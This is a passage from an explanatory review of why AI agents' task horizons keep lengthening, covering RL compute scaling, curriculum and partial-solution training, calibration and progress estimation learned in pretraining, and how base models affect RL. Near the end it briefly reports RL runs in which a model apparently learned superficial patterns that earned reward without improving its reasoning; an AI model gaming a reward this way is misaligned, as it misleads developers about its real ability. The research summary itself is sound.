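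In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a similar idea into a forecast of advanced AI. Her "effective horizon length" is, roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. It describes how slowly feedback arrives, so it differs from METR's time horizon. In her formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, so if feedback takes a thousand times as long, training needs a thousand times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts a later comparison which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that includes spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. Faster growth can supply the compute for somewhat longer horizons, but it doesn't reduce how much compute long tasks need relative to short ones.

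### Why progress did not slow as expected

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that reinforcement learning (RL) would scale as pretraining had. The relation between compute and performance is well measured for pretraining, but he knew of no well-fitted public trend for RL. He cited Ord's estimate that a gain the size of one GPT generation would require about a million times as much RL compute.

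A few months later, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel (2026) offered a prize for explaining why progress seemed as fast as before, and perhaps faster. He had expected it to slow for two reasons. As tasks lengthen, an agent must do days of work before anyone can tell whether the work is correct, so each unit of compute yields less reward signal. RL compute had also grown by many factors of ten between GPT-4 and o3, an increase that developers could not repeat straight away.

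One of three possible answers Goedecke gives in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* is that developers may have learned to use their compute far more efficiently, largely by removing mistakes. He retells a story that the first training run for GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. He thinks fixing such errors could plausibly outweigh the extra compute that longer tasks require, but he doesn't estimate how much compute it saves. Greenblatt writes that he finds it hard to imagine more than a fourfold gain from avoiding messed-up training runs, and that even this would amount to only about half a year of progress. If he is right, fixing errors can't explain a trend that has lasted for years.

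Goedecke also suspects that people are poor judges of AI progress now that models rival them on many topics. People can easily spot a weaker model's mistakes but may not recognise when a model is smarter than they are, so progress might have slowed without anyone noticing. This is a weak objection to METR's chart, which is based on completed tasks, not impressions, but a stronger one for work that is hard to score. OpenAI's internal figures also don't rule out slower progress on everyday work than the benchmark suggests.

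Goedecke's remaining answer is that capability depends on more than intelligence, and that some of the other traits may be easy to instil. Apple researchers had asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which require moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time, and reported that the models failed on the larger ones. Goedecke argues that the models failed because they declined to start once it was clear that the solution would take hundreds of moves, even though they could easily write a program to solve the puzzle. He guesses that training on longer records of agents at work made later models less likely to give up. Nobody has shown that this explains the trend, but it would fit the point about useful bits, because persistence is a single habit that helps on every long task, so a model might learn it from relatively little reward signal.

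Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the steady trend came from many separate advances, including better tasks and scoring programs for RL. He therefore expected further improvements of this kind to continue the trend, with no special jump when companies obtained good training tasks. He thought companies could afford such tasks, since a billion dollars would buy 100,000 at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100. He wrote that if the trend continued, within three years models would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a person a month. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that requires a doubling about every six months. METR's later figures show that progress did continue, but faster than this, so he may have underestimated its speed.

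In early 2026, one forecaster expected the horizon's doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to about seven months during 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had similarly suggested that RL compute would probably be slower and harder to scale up. In November 2026, the press reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shows no such slowdown.

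But it doesn't yet refute the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 12-hour horizon. If the horizon had doubled in seven months, the best model in September would have reached about 24 hours, compared with the working week of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 covers that difference. Companies also don't publish how much of their compute goes to RL, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecaster's condition has been met.

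Part of the explanation may be that success becomes rarer only when tasks get longer relative to the model's horizon. A ten-hour task is hopeless for training a model with a one-hour horizon but close to ideal for one with a ten-hour horizon, because about half of that model's attempts succeed. Developers who lengthen tasks in step with their models' abilities can therefore avoid much of the slowdown from rarer success. Attempts still take longer, and credit is still spread more thinly.

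### The catch-22 and two ways round it

Some skills may be needed only on long tasks. A mathematician who spends months on a theorem has to choose which lemmas, or intermediate results, are worth proving, and a model that practises only short proofs may never need to make that choice well. In an online debate about long-horizon training, one participant argued that RL on very hard theorems would teach this skill. Another called this a catch-22. RL finds long solutions only when the model can already nearly produce them, and a model that chooses lemmas badly will almost never prove a very hard theorem, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce.

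One possible solution is to make the tasks gradually harder. Even very small models occasionally solve difficult mathematics problems given thousands of tries, so each level of difficulty might supply enough successes to prepare a model for the next. The sceptic in the debate expected this to fail beyond a certain complexity, arguing that RL draws out existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

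In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested gradual lengthening by joining short problems into chains. They rewrote primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. For example, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem might determine the price of a wallet in the second. The model saw the whole chain at once, and its reward depended only on the final answer.

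They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with a variant of GRPO, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. They trained three other models with the same amount of compute, one only on single problems, one only on chains of five, and one on a random mixture of lengths. The table gives the percentage of unseen chains that each model solved.

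| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Only the gradual curriculum clearly helped on chains of three or more. Training on chains of five alone left the model slightly worse at them than before, as one would expect if it hardly ever earned a reward.

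The untrained model also did much worse on chains than its accuracy on single problems would suggest. It solved 82.8% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that chains require skills that practice on single problems doesn't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

They also tested whether the curriculum had taught the model anything new or had only made its existing solutions more common. They gave each model up to 128 tries at chains of six to eight problems, longer than any used in training. The model trained on single problems did no better than the untrained one, while the curriculum model stayed well ahead of both. This is evidence against the sceptic's claim, at least for this model on this kind of task.

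Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on ordinary GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

Motwani and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of the method, in which the ratio of signal to noise in an update is proportional to *N* × *s*, where *N* is the number of attempts and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, *s* is about 1.2% for 20 steps and 0.013% for 40. The number of attempts needed per update therefore grows exponentially with length when the model trains directly on the full length. With a curriculum, the model has already mastered the earlier steps when a new one is added, so the number needed grows only in proportion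 to length.

The proof assumes that the model masters each stage, but in the experiment the model still failed on 41% of chains of two by the end. The chains are also easier than the projects METR has in mind, because the prompt lists the subproblems in order. The curriculum can teach a model to carry results forward reliably, but it gives no practice in deciding which lemma to prove.

Qu and colleagues started with problems that were already too hard for the model and gave it part of the answer. They collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of a written solution from which the model finished correctly at least once. During RL, the model worked on each problem both with and without this opening. It trained only on what it wrote, not on the text of the opening. They named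 the method privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) because the model has privileged information but still explores with its own attempts.

The training also included easier problems, which developers usually mix in. The table shows how often the model solved the hard problems in a single attempt after training, without seeing any part of the solution. Before training, the success rate was 0.6%.

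| Training problems | Ordinary RL | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

Ordinary RL did surprisingly well on the hard problems alone. The model occasionally succeeded by luck, and training then reinforced what had worked. So RL can sometimes work even when the success rate is close to zero, given enough attempts. POPE raised the success rate on single attempts by only two percentage points, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 33% to 43%.

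Giving the model part of a solution helped more when easy problems were present. Without this help, RL improved the model mainly on problems it could already solve and made slow progress on the others, an effect known as ray interference. Partial solutions largely prevented this because the hard problems also produced rewards from early on. Rewarding the model for more varied word choices, a common way to encourage exploration, had not helped.

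The model had trained on the hard problems in this table. On new problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, POPE raised the success rate from 37.0% to 40.5% in the version with about 1,000 easy problems. It made almost no difference on AIME 2025.

Training the model to imitate the complete written solutions gave a success rate of only 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48% to 34%. Training it to imitate the opening of a written solution followed by its own successful continuation gave 5.1% on the hard problems. These results support the claim that predicting every token of a good attempt can teach a model less than RL does, even though it supplies far more bits.

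What the model learned with help seems to carry over to problems it solves without help because the model often goes back over earlier steps. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or refer to the opening it had been given, it solved more problems with help but fewer without. Their explanation is that by reworking the opening, the model learns to succeed from points it could also have reached by itself.

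POPE requires a known solution, so it can be used on competition problems but not on unfinished research. Qu and colleagues also expect it to work poorly when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because the model can't make much use of a hint it doesn't understand. For a problem nobody has solved, the model would need another source of promising starting points, such as what it has learned from how people worked on similar problems.

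## What pretraining teaches about a good intermediate artifact

People leave a lot of unfinished work in public, often with a record of how it turned out. Programmers save changes to a project in small units called commits and propose larger changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before accepting or rejecting. A bug report may list several failed fixes before the one that worked. Question-and-answer sites mark the answer that the asker accepted, mathematicians publish proofs built from lemmas, and some drafts circulate with an editor's comments in the margin. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn which intermediate artifacts, such as plans, lemmas and half-built programs, tend to come before success.

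Developers seek out this material. *Seed-Coder* (2025), the report on a family of code models, describes a pretraining set of 74 million commits from 140,000 projects, about 100 billion tokens. In each sample, the model gets the programmer's description of a change and some of the code from before it, and predicts which files changed and how. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes adding substantially more pull requests and code reviews, rearranged to look more like real development work.

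### From prediction to judgement

Take an attempt at a task, stopped halfway. Bayes' rule relates its chance of success to how often successful attempts look like this at the halfway point:

P(success | task, partial work) = P(partial work | task, success) × P(success | task) / P(partial work | task)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is the chance that a successful attempt passes through this partial work, and the second is how often attempts at the task succeed at all. The denominator only scales the result so that the chances of success and failure add up to 1. For this reason people often leave it out and write "is proportional to" instead of the equals sign. Dividing the formula for success by the one for failure also removes it:

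odds after seeing the work = odds before × P(partial work | task, success) / P(partial work | task, failure)

Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer's half-finished fix disables the "Pay" button after the first click. Suppose also that reviewers accept 60% of fixes for bugs like this (all the numbers here are invented), so the odds of acceptance start at 1.5. If 10% of accepted fixes and 40% of rejected ones begin with only this change, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.10/0.40 = 0.375, a 27% chance. A second programmer has started by making the server number each order and ignore repeated payments for the same number. If 30% of accepted fixes and 10% of rejected ones begin this way, the odds rise to 1.5 × 0.30/0.10 = 4.5, an 82% chance.

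A language model is trained on discussions, not on these percentages. Where a review begins, it has to assign probabilities to the possible next words. After the button fix, a likely comment is that a browser may resend the payment when the connection drops, even without a second click. To give that comment a high probability, the model needs some representation of what the change fails to cover. A shortcut could also raise the probability somewhat, such as the pattern that reviewers tend to object to very short fixes in payment code.

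Any one document puts only weak pressure on a model to learn this. With a 60% acceptance rate, the verdict carries at most 0.97 bits, compared with about 6,000 bits in a 2,000-token discussion, by Ord's estimate. The reviewer's explanation adds more, and there are many reviews. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) describes a collection of 12.2 million GitHub review comments from less than three years, chosen because they had led to later changes in the code. The researchers traced comments back to the code just before the repair, which gives the sequence of unfinished work, criticism and improvement that the argument depends on.

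### Asking for the chance of being right

A base model continues documents, so a researcher who wants a verdict from it has to write a document in which a verdict comes next. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) with four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly always without any training beyond pretraining. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gave to "(A)", which they call P(True), is its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

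The goal was for these estimates to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being correct would be correct. Without examples, calibration was poor, and P(True) usually stayed near 50%. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, calibration became reasonably good. On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and short programs, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the ability to judge answers improves faster with size than the ability to produce them.

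The model's judgement of a single answer also improved considerably on questions with short answers when the prompt included five of its own attempts at the question for comparison. The improvement was smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions, which are closer to the intermediate artifacts of a long task.

P(True) applies to finished answers. A second experiment, which required training, comes closer to judging partial progress. Kadavath and colleagues had the model try each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone what share of its tries would be right. Adding a hint towards the solution of a mathematics problem raised the predicted chance of success, and the prediction also responded appropriately to misleading hints. This prediction is close to a value function, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the current point. The predictor's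 accuracy carried over only partly to new kinds of task. Given one question that the model could usually answer and one that it couldn't, the predictor ranked them correctly 86% of the time on trivia, but 69% of the time on Python functions and 62% on mathematics problems.

Later work supports the claim that pretraining produces this calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording, and found nearly all base models well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. When the base models wrote out their steps first, however, they became underconfident on mathematics. Further training can also worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found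 that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%. Agents have had a lot of further training and reason before nearly everything they do, so good calibration in a base model doesn't guarantee it in an agent.

Pretraining also affects whether a model can judge its own answers well enough to improve its results. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model gains by scoring its own answers and favouring those it rates highly. The smallest models gained nothing or lost accuracy with nearly every scoring method, though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. With some methods, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute.

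### Progress in a shuffled film

When a robot folds a dress, there is no result to mark right or wrong until it finishes. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts images as well as text, what percentage of the task was complete in each frame of a video. They did not train the model on robot data.

When they showed the model the frames in order, it wrote steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was making progress. They suspected that it was relying on the order, so they shuffled the frames. They told the model which frame came first, because some videos make equal sense backwards, and asked it to give each of the other frames a percentage based on what the frame showed.

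To score the method, Ma and colleagues used videos of skilled demonstrations, in which progress should rise with time, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. A score of 1 means the orders match perfectly, and −1 means they are reversed. On RT-1, a large collection of demonstrations, the average was 0.74. The average fell to −0.08 when the model saw one frame at a time, so it needed other frames from the same attempt for comparison. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as hanging up a shirt or removing gears from a board, the median was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example with the correct percentages.

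These scores measure whether a model can put a successful attempt in order, which is easier than recognising that an attempt has gone wrong. The paper tested that harder skill on six simulated tasks, using a robot that succeeded about half the time and classing an attempt as a success if its correlation was above 0.5. This was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, successes and failures had similar correlations.

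They also used the percentages to give more weight to useful movements when training a real robot. Success improved on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one, and fell on the two with the lowest correlations, where the overhead camera didn't show enough detail to judge progress.

Researchers have since tried other ways to get the estimate. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to a statement that the task is complete, much as Kadavath and colleagues did, instead of a percentage that the model writes. The assumption of success has been harder to remove. *D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods often find progress in failed attempts, and that the strongest general models, when simply asked, give little more than a verdict of success or failure. It proposes having the model first describe what happens in the video, then assess the description against explicit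 criteria. With these two steps, models without special training matched or beat models trained to score robot videos.

### The World Potential Model

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether judging a language agent's progress requires a separately trained evaluator, or whether a prompt can elicit the judgement from what a model already knows. They call a model prompted in this way a World Potential Model.

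One way to define progress is as what an attempt has already accomplished towards its goal. Measured this way, progress should be the same whoever continues the work. A value function instead estimates future success, which does depend on who continues, because a good agent may rescue a position that a weak one would lose. This approach also avoids asking for a percentage, since it is easier to judge that finding a vital clue is progress than that the task is now 63% complete.

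In the basic test, the model reads the task and the records of two unfinished attempts, gives its reasoning and says which attempt has made more progress. In the other test, it reads one record and a list of milestones and picks the milestone the attempt has reached. For cleaning a cup, the list runs from "not started", through finding the cup, picking it up and carrying it to the sink, to "task complete". A model wrote each list beforehand from the task description and one successful expert attempt, and gave every milestone a value between 0 and 1.

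Zhao and colleagues used two text-based simulations, the household tasks of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, whose tasks come from primary-school science. Both offer a way to check the answers. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for completed subgoals. For ALFWorld they used a planning program that finds the number of steps still needed, and defined progress as

progress = 1 − (steps still needed now) / (steps needed at the start)

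They left out pairs of attempts that differed by 0.12 or less on this scale. They also inspected 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the program's ordering every time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | ALFWorld, two attempts | ALFWorld, milestones | ScienceWorld, two attempts | ScienceWorld, milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 15.3 |
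| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.7 | 58.0 | 97.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 60.0 | 81.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 | 80.7 | 96.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.3 | 82.0 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.3 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.7 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 70.0 |

The models picked the more advanced attempt 92.5% of the time on average and the right milestone 74.7% of the time. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, and if the test was that size, gaps of two or three points between models mean little. The models clearly did much better than random guessing, but that is a weak baseline. Attempts usually get further as they go on, so always picking the longer record would probably beat 50% too, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

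They then used the milestones in reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, based on the final outcome. In their version, each action also gains or loses credit as the milestone value rises or falls after it, an idea related to an older theory of reward potentials. Qwen3-VL-32B judged the milestones and stayed fixed during training. The task completion rates are averages over three training runs for each method.

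| Trained model | Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | With milestone values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 10.9 | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceWorld | 8.6 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 15.6 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 13.3 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 22.7 | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 19.5 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

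The milestone values helped in all six cases, by 5.1 points on average. Pretrained knowledge may not explain the whole gain, because the milestones came from a successful expert attempt at each task, and training with outcome rewards alone didn't include that information. The judge was also several times larger than the models being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can judge work at the limit of its own ability.

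The results also do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because all seven judges had been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which could have taught them to compare attempts. Running the same test on a base model and its tuned version would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

The largest limitation is the choice of tasks. Attempts in the training experiment ended after 30 actions at most, and each task breaks down into accomplishments that anybody can recognise, such as holding the cup. Few long projects are like that. A program can be nine-tenths written on a design that will never work, and a mathematician may not know for months whether a lemma was progress. In such cases, what an attempt has accomplished may be a poor guide to its chance of success, which matters more to an agent deciding whether to carry on.

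### What published work leaves out

Most published text shows a result but not how its author reached it. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) call such text passive data in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. The record of a game of Go, for example, lists the players' moves without their reasons.

Bayes' rule shows why this matters for judging unfinished work. A model can learn what successful attempts look like halfway through if their histories are public. But it also needs to know what failed attempts look like at the same stage, and people publish far fewer of those. The rules for choosing training data can widen the gap. Seed-Coder takes commits only from projects with at least 100 stars (users who marked the project as a favourite), 100 commits and 100 days of activity, which excludes most abandoned projects. Some surviving projects also lose their early history. Researchers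 tracing GitHub reviews back to the original code lost some reviews because projects had deleted their old commits to save space.

Reviews and rejected pull requests fill part of this gap for software. Mathematics has fewer such records, because published proofs seldom mention the lemmas that turned out not to help. If the argument from pretraining is right, models should be better at judging half-finished code than half-finished proofs, other things being equal.

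### Likely work and good work

Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, even when that text is bad. In the invented web shop example, each of the two half-finished fixes makes up 22% of all attempts. A model that just wrote the next fix would produce them equally often, although one has a 27% chance of acceptance and the other 82%. Whatever the model has learned about those chances affects its predictions of the review, but not which fix it writes. Using that knowledge to choose a fix requires something more, such as asking the model for a verdict or training it further.

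*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) makes that connection during pretraining. The method hides the next 128 tokens of a document and collects several candidates to fill the gap: the original passage, a version rewritten by a fully trained model, and, later in training, attempts by the model being trained. The fully trained model then judges the candidates, and training makes the best one more likely. In one variant, training also makes the worst one less likely.

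The experiments tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When training continued from an already pretrained model, judges preferred the resulting model's writing to an ordinarily trained model's in up to 86.3% of comparisons. Factual accuracy improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5%, relative to the ordinary model. When training started from scratch, the win rate rose by 31.1 points and safety improved by 14.4%.

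This answers part of the objection, because the model no longer learns to imitate every passage regardless of quality. But the judgement comes from a model that has already finished its training, so the method transfers judgement without explaining how a model first acquires it. A 128-token passage is also short enough to judge by reading it, whereas the value of an intermediate artifact depends on what happens later. Before Tan and colleagues trained one of their judges, it tended to prefer passages that felt complete over passages that fitted the context better. A judge with that habit would undervalue good work that is visibly unfinished. Training on pairs of original and deliberately spoiled passages helped correct the habit.

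### A model's own mistakes

The mistakes in human text may look different from a model's own. Kadavath and colleagues found signs of this in their base models, which had more trouble judging their own answers than options written by people. Models of every size were also better at classifying answers as right or wrong when the answers came from smaller models. One possible reason is that a model is less likely to give an answer it could easily recognize as wrong, so the mistakes it does make tend to be hard for it to detect.

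Instruction tuning may add a bias toward the model's own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are considerably more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. Part of the problem may therefore come from how the question is framed, and showing an agent its own half-finished work as if someone else had written it might help.

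Another reply is to put mistakes into the training data. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) tried this with models that predict the amino acid sequence of a protein fragment. The researchers inserted wrong amino acids into the pretraining sequences, each followed by a special marker and a correction. This made the models more accurate on all nine species tested, and the gain was larger when the inserted errors resembled those a model really makes. Adding such data only in later fine-tuning gave almost no improvement, and those models never used the marker. That supports teaching correction early, though a wrong amino acid is a much simpler mistake than a bad plan.

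### Whether prediction can teach reasoning

Han and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that a model trained to predict text can lower its error by exploiting patterns that happen to accompany the right answer, without learning the procedure that produces it. If so, its judgement of unfinished work would rest on similar patterns and fail on work unlike anything in its training data, where an agent doing new research would need it most. They propose replacing next-token pretraining with reinforcement learning from the start.

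The first evidence comes from simple programming problems in two obscure languages. One has only eight commands, and in the other, Befunge, a program can run in any direction across a grid. The prompt contained the rules and worked examples. Six models from 2024 averaged about 12% correct in the first language and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had the most reinforcement learning, got 64% to 71% correct when printing two-letter words in the first language, while no other model got above 13%. But o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time, and no model got above 2% on the harder Befunge problems.

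Their second experiment is modeled on DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through reinforcement learning, while its stronger successor AlphaZero used no human games. Han and colleagues trained small versions of both on a 9×9 board. The agent that learned without expert games won every game against one that only imitated experts. Against agents that imitated experts and then had reinforcement learning, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how strictly a penalty kept those agents close to their earlier play. Developers often use such a penalty with language models to stop them from producing nonsense that earns reward. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent might play equally well.

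Go suits their proposal because even a random player finishes games, and somebody always wins. A model that produced random words would almost never solve a problem stated in English. They acknowledge this and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens, but how to transfer what a model learns there to ordinary language is still an open question.

For language they could test only a substitute. They trained a small pretrained model, Qwen 1.5B, to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. When they trained it to imitate answers without reasoning before reinforcement learning, its final accuracy was only 80%, and it had stopped writing out its steps. This is good evidence against that kind of training. But the most successful model had also been through ordinary pretraining, so the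 experiment can't show that pretraining is the obstacle.

Other evidence suggests that prediction does teach some of the habit of checking, though not very firmly. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested OLMo-2 models saved at different points in pretraining and found that they pointed out errors more often as training went on. In a test about the behaviour of short programs, they could point out errors well before they could correct them. But models seldom check their work unprompted. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a base model spontaneously reconsidered its work on only about 0.6% of a set of mathematics problems, although its internal activity already differed between text that reflects on earlier steps and text that doesn't. In the training run that *SRPO* (2025) describes, checking and backtracking were also rare at first and became steadily more common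 during reinforcement learning.

A compromise is to keep the pretraining text but change the model's task. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason about a passage and then predict the next sentence. A second model awards 1 if the prediction means the same as the original sentence and 0 if it doesn't. In a variant, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. This training encourages the model to work out why the author took the next step, which the text leaves out.

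Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B-Base after a short round of instruction tuning. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The training text included selected mathematics questions and answers as well as general web pages, so direct practice may explain part of the AIME gain. The method needs no human scoring because the document supplies the answer. However, it needs far more computing than ordinary pretraining because the model writes eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each for every sentence.

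## How horizons can lengthen without more reinforcement learning

Developers can lengthen an agent's time horizon without more reinforcement learning (RL). They can start with a better base model, which makes fewer mistakes and may also learn more from the same amount of RL. They can also train the model to imitate records of long tasks, or leave the model unchanged and improve the software around it. Companies usually do several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

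### A better base model makes fewer errors

Because errors compound, a small gain in accuracy per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. That gain can come from sources other than RL. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models were more accurate per step.

GPT-4.5's performance on METR's tasks hints at the same effect. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, having trained it with about ten times the compute of the original GPT-4 but not to reason at length before answering. A participant in an online discussion put its 50% horizon at 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4 was two years older, so better data and methods probably account for part of the rise. The same participant noted that GPT-4.5's training included written-out reasoning, and some of that may have come from models trained with RL.

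GPT-4.5 also shows the drawback of relying on size. OpenAI soon withdrew it, and Ord lists the cost of serving very large models among the reasons pretraining has grown more slowly since GPT-4.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. Its price is about five times higher, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as some evidence that the model is about five times larger. It scored above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, considers unsurprising for a larger model. METR also measured a longer 80% horizon for it than for Claude Opus 4.6, although the margins of error overlap. Todd lists other possible causes of the jump, including that models may be learning general skills for working as agents. Outsiders can't tell from the price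 or the scores how much RL Mythos had, so they can't credit the improvement to size alone.

Models seem increasingly able to reason without writing anything down, which is better evidence that something other than RL is improving. A model produces each token in one run through its network, called a forward pass. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), more RL does not seem to increase the number of reasoning steps a model can do in a single pass. Yet the amount of reasoning models can do in one pass appears to be growing exponentially, perhaps because models are getting larger. A model that does more in each pass can handle with a few tokens what once took a long chain of written reasoning, so it also has fewer chances to make a mistake.

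### A better base model can gain more from the same RL

Better pretraining could also make each unit of RL more productive. This is hard to test on commercial models, because their training data are vast and mixed, and putting many versions through both pretraining and RL would cost too much. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests it with chess instead. The researchers pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate artificial examples of reasoning about chess. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, where a program can check the answer.

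At any given amount of RL compute, the researchers could predict a model's score well from its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The rate at which models improved during RL also increased roughly linearly with the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, where copies with longer pretraining improved faster during RL and reached higher scores.

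This is direct evidence that better pretraining can substitute for some additional RL. But a chess puzzle takes far fewer decisions than a day of programming, and the largest model in the study was very small compared with commercial models.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pretraining RL can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied GRPO to each copy until it stopped improving. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of GSM8K problems that the model solved in a single attempt from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, even though it never trained the model on the written solutions.

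The earliest results varied with the random seed. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, 2026), an earlier blog post about the work, explains that the researchers ran RL on the early copies with four seeds and reported the best one. Some runs barely improved on the test problems, even though their training rewards looked almost identical to those of the successful runs. In the weaker runs, the model had probably learned superficial patterns that earned reward without improving its reasoning.

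RL was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. It raised the model's scores, but they remained lower than those of models fine-tuned on written solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text, scored higher before and after RL, but gained no more from RL than the smaller model had. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL, and RL alone then matched supervised fine-tuning.

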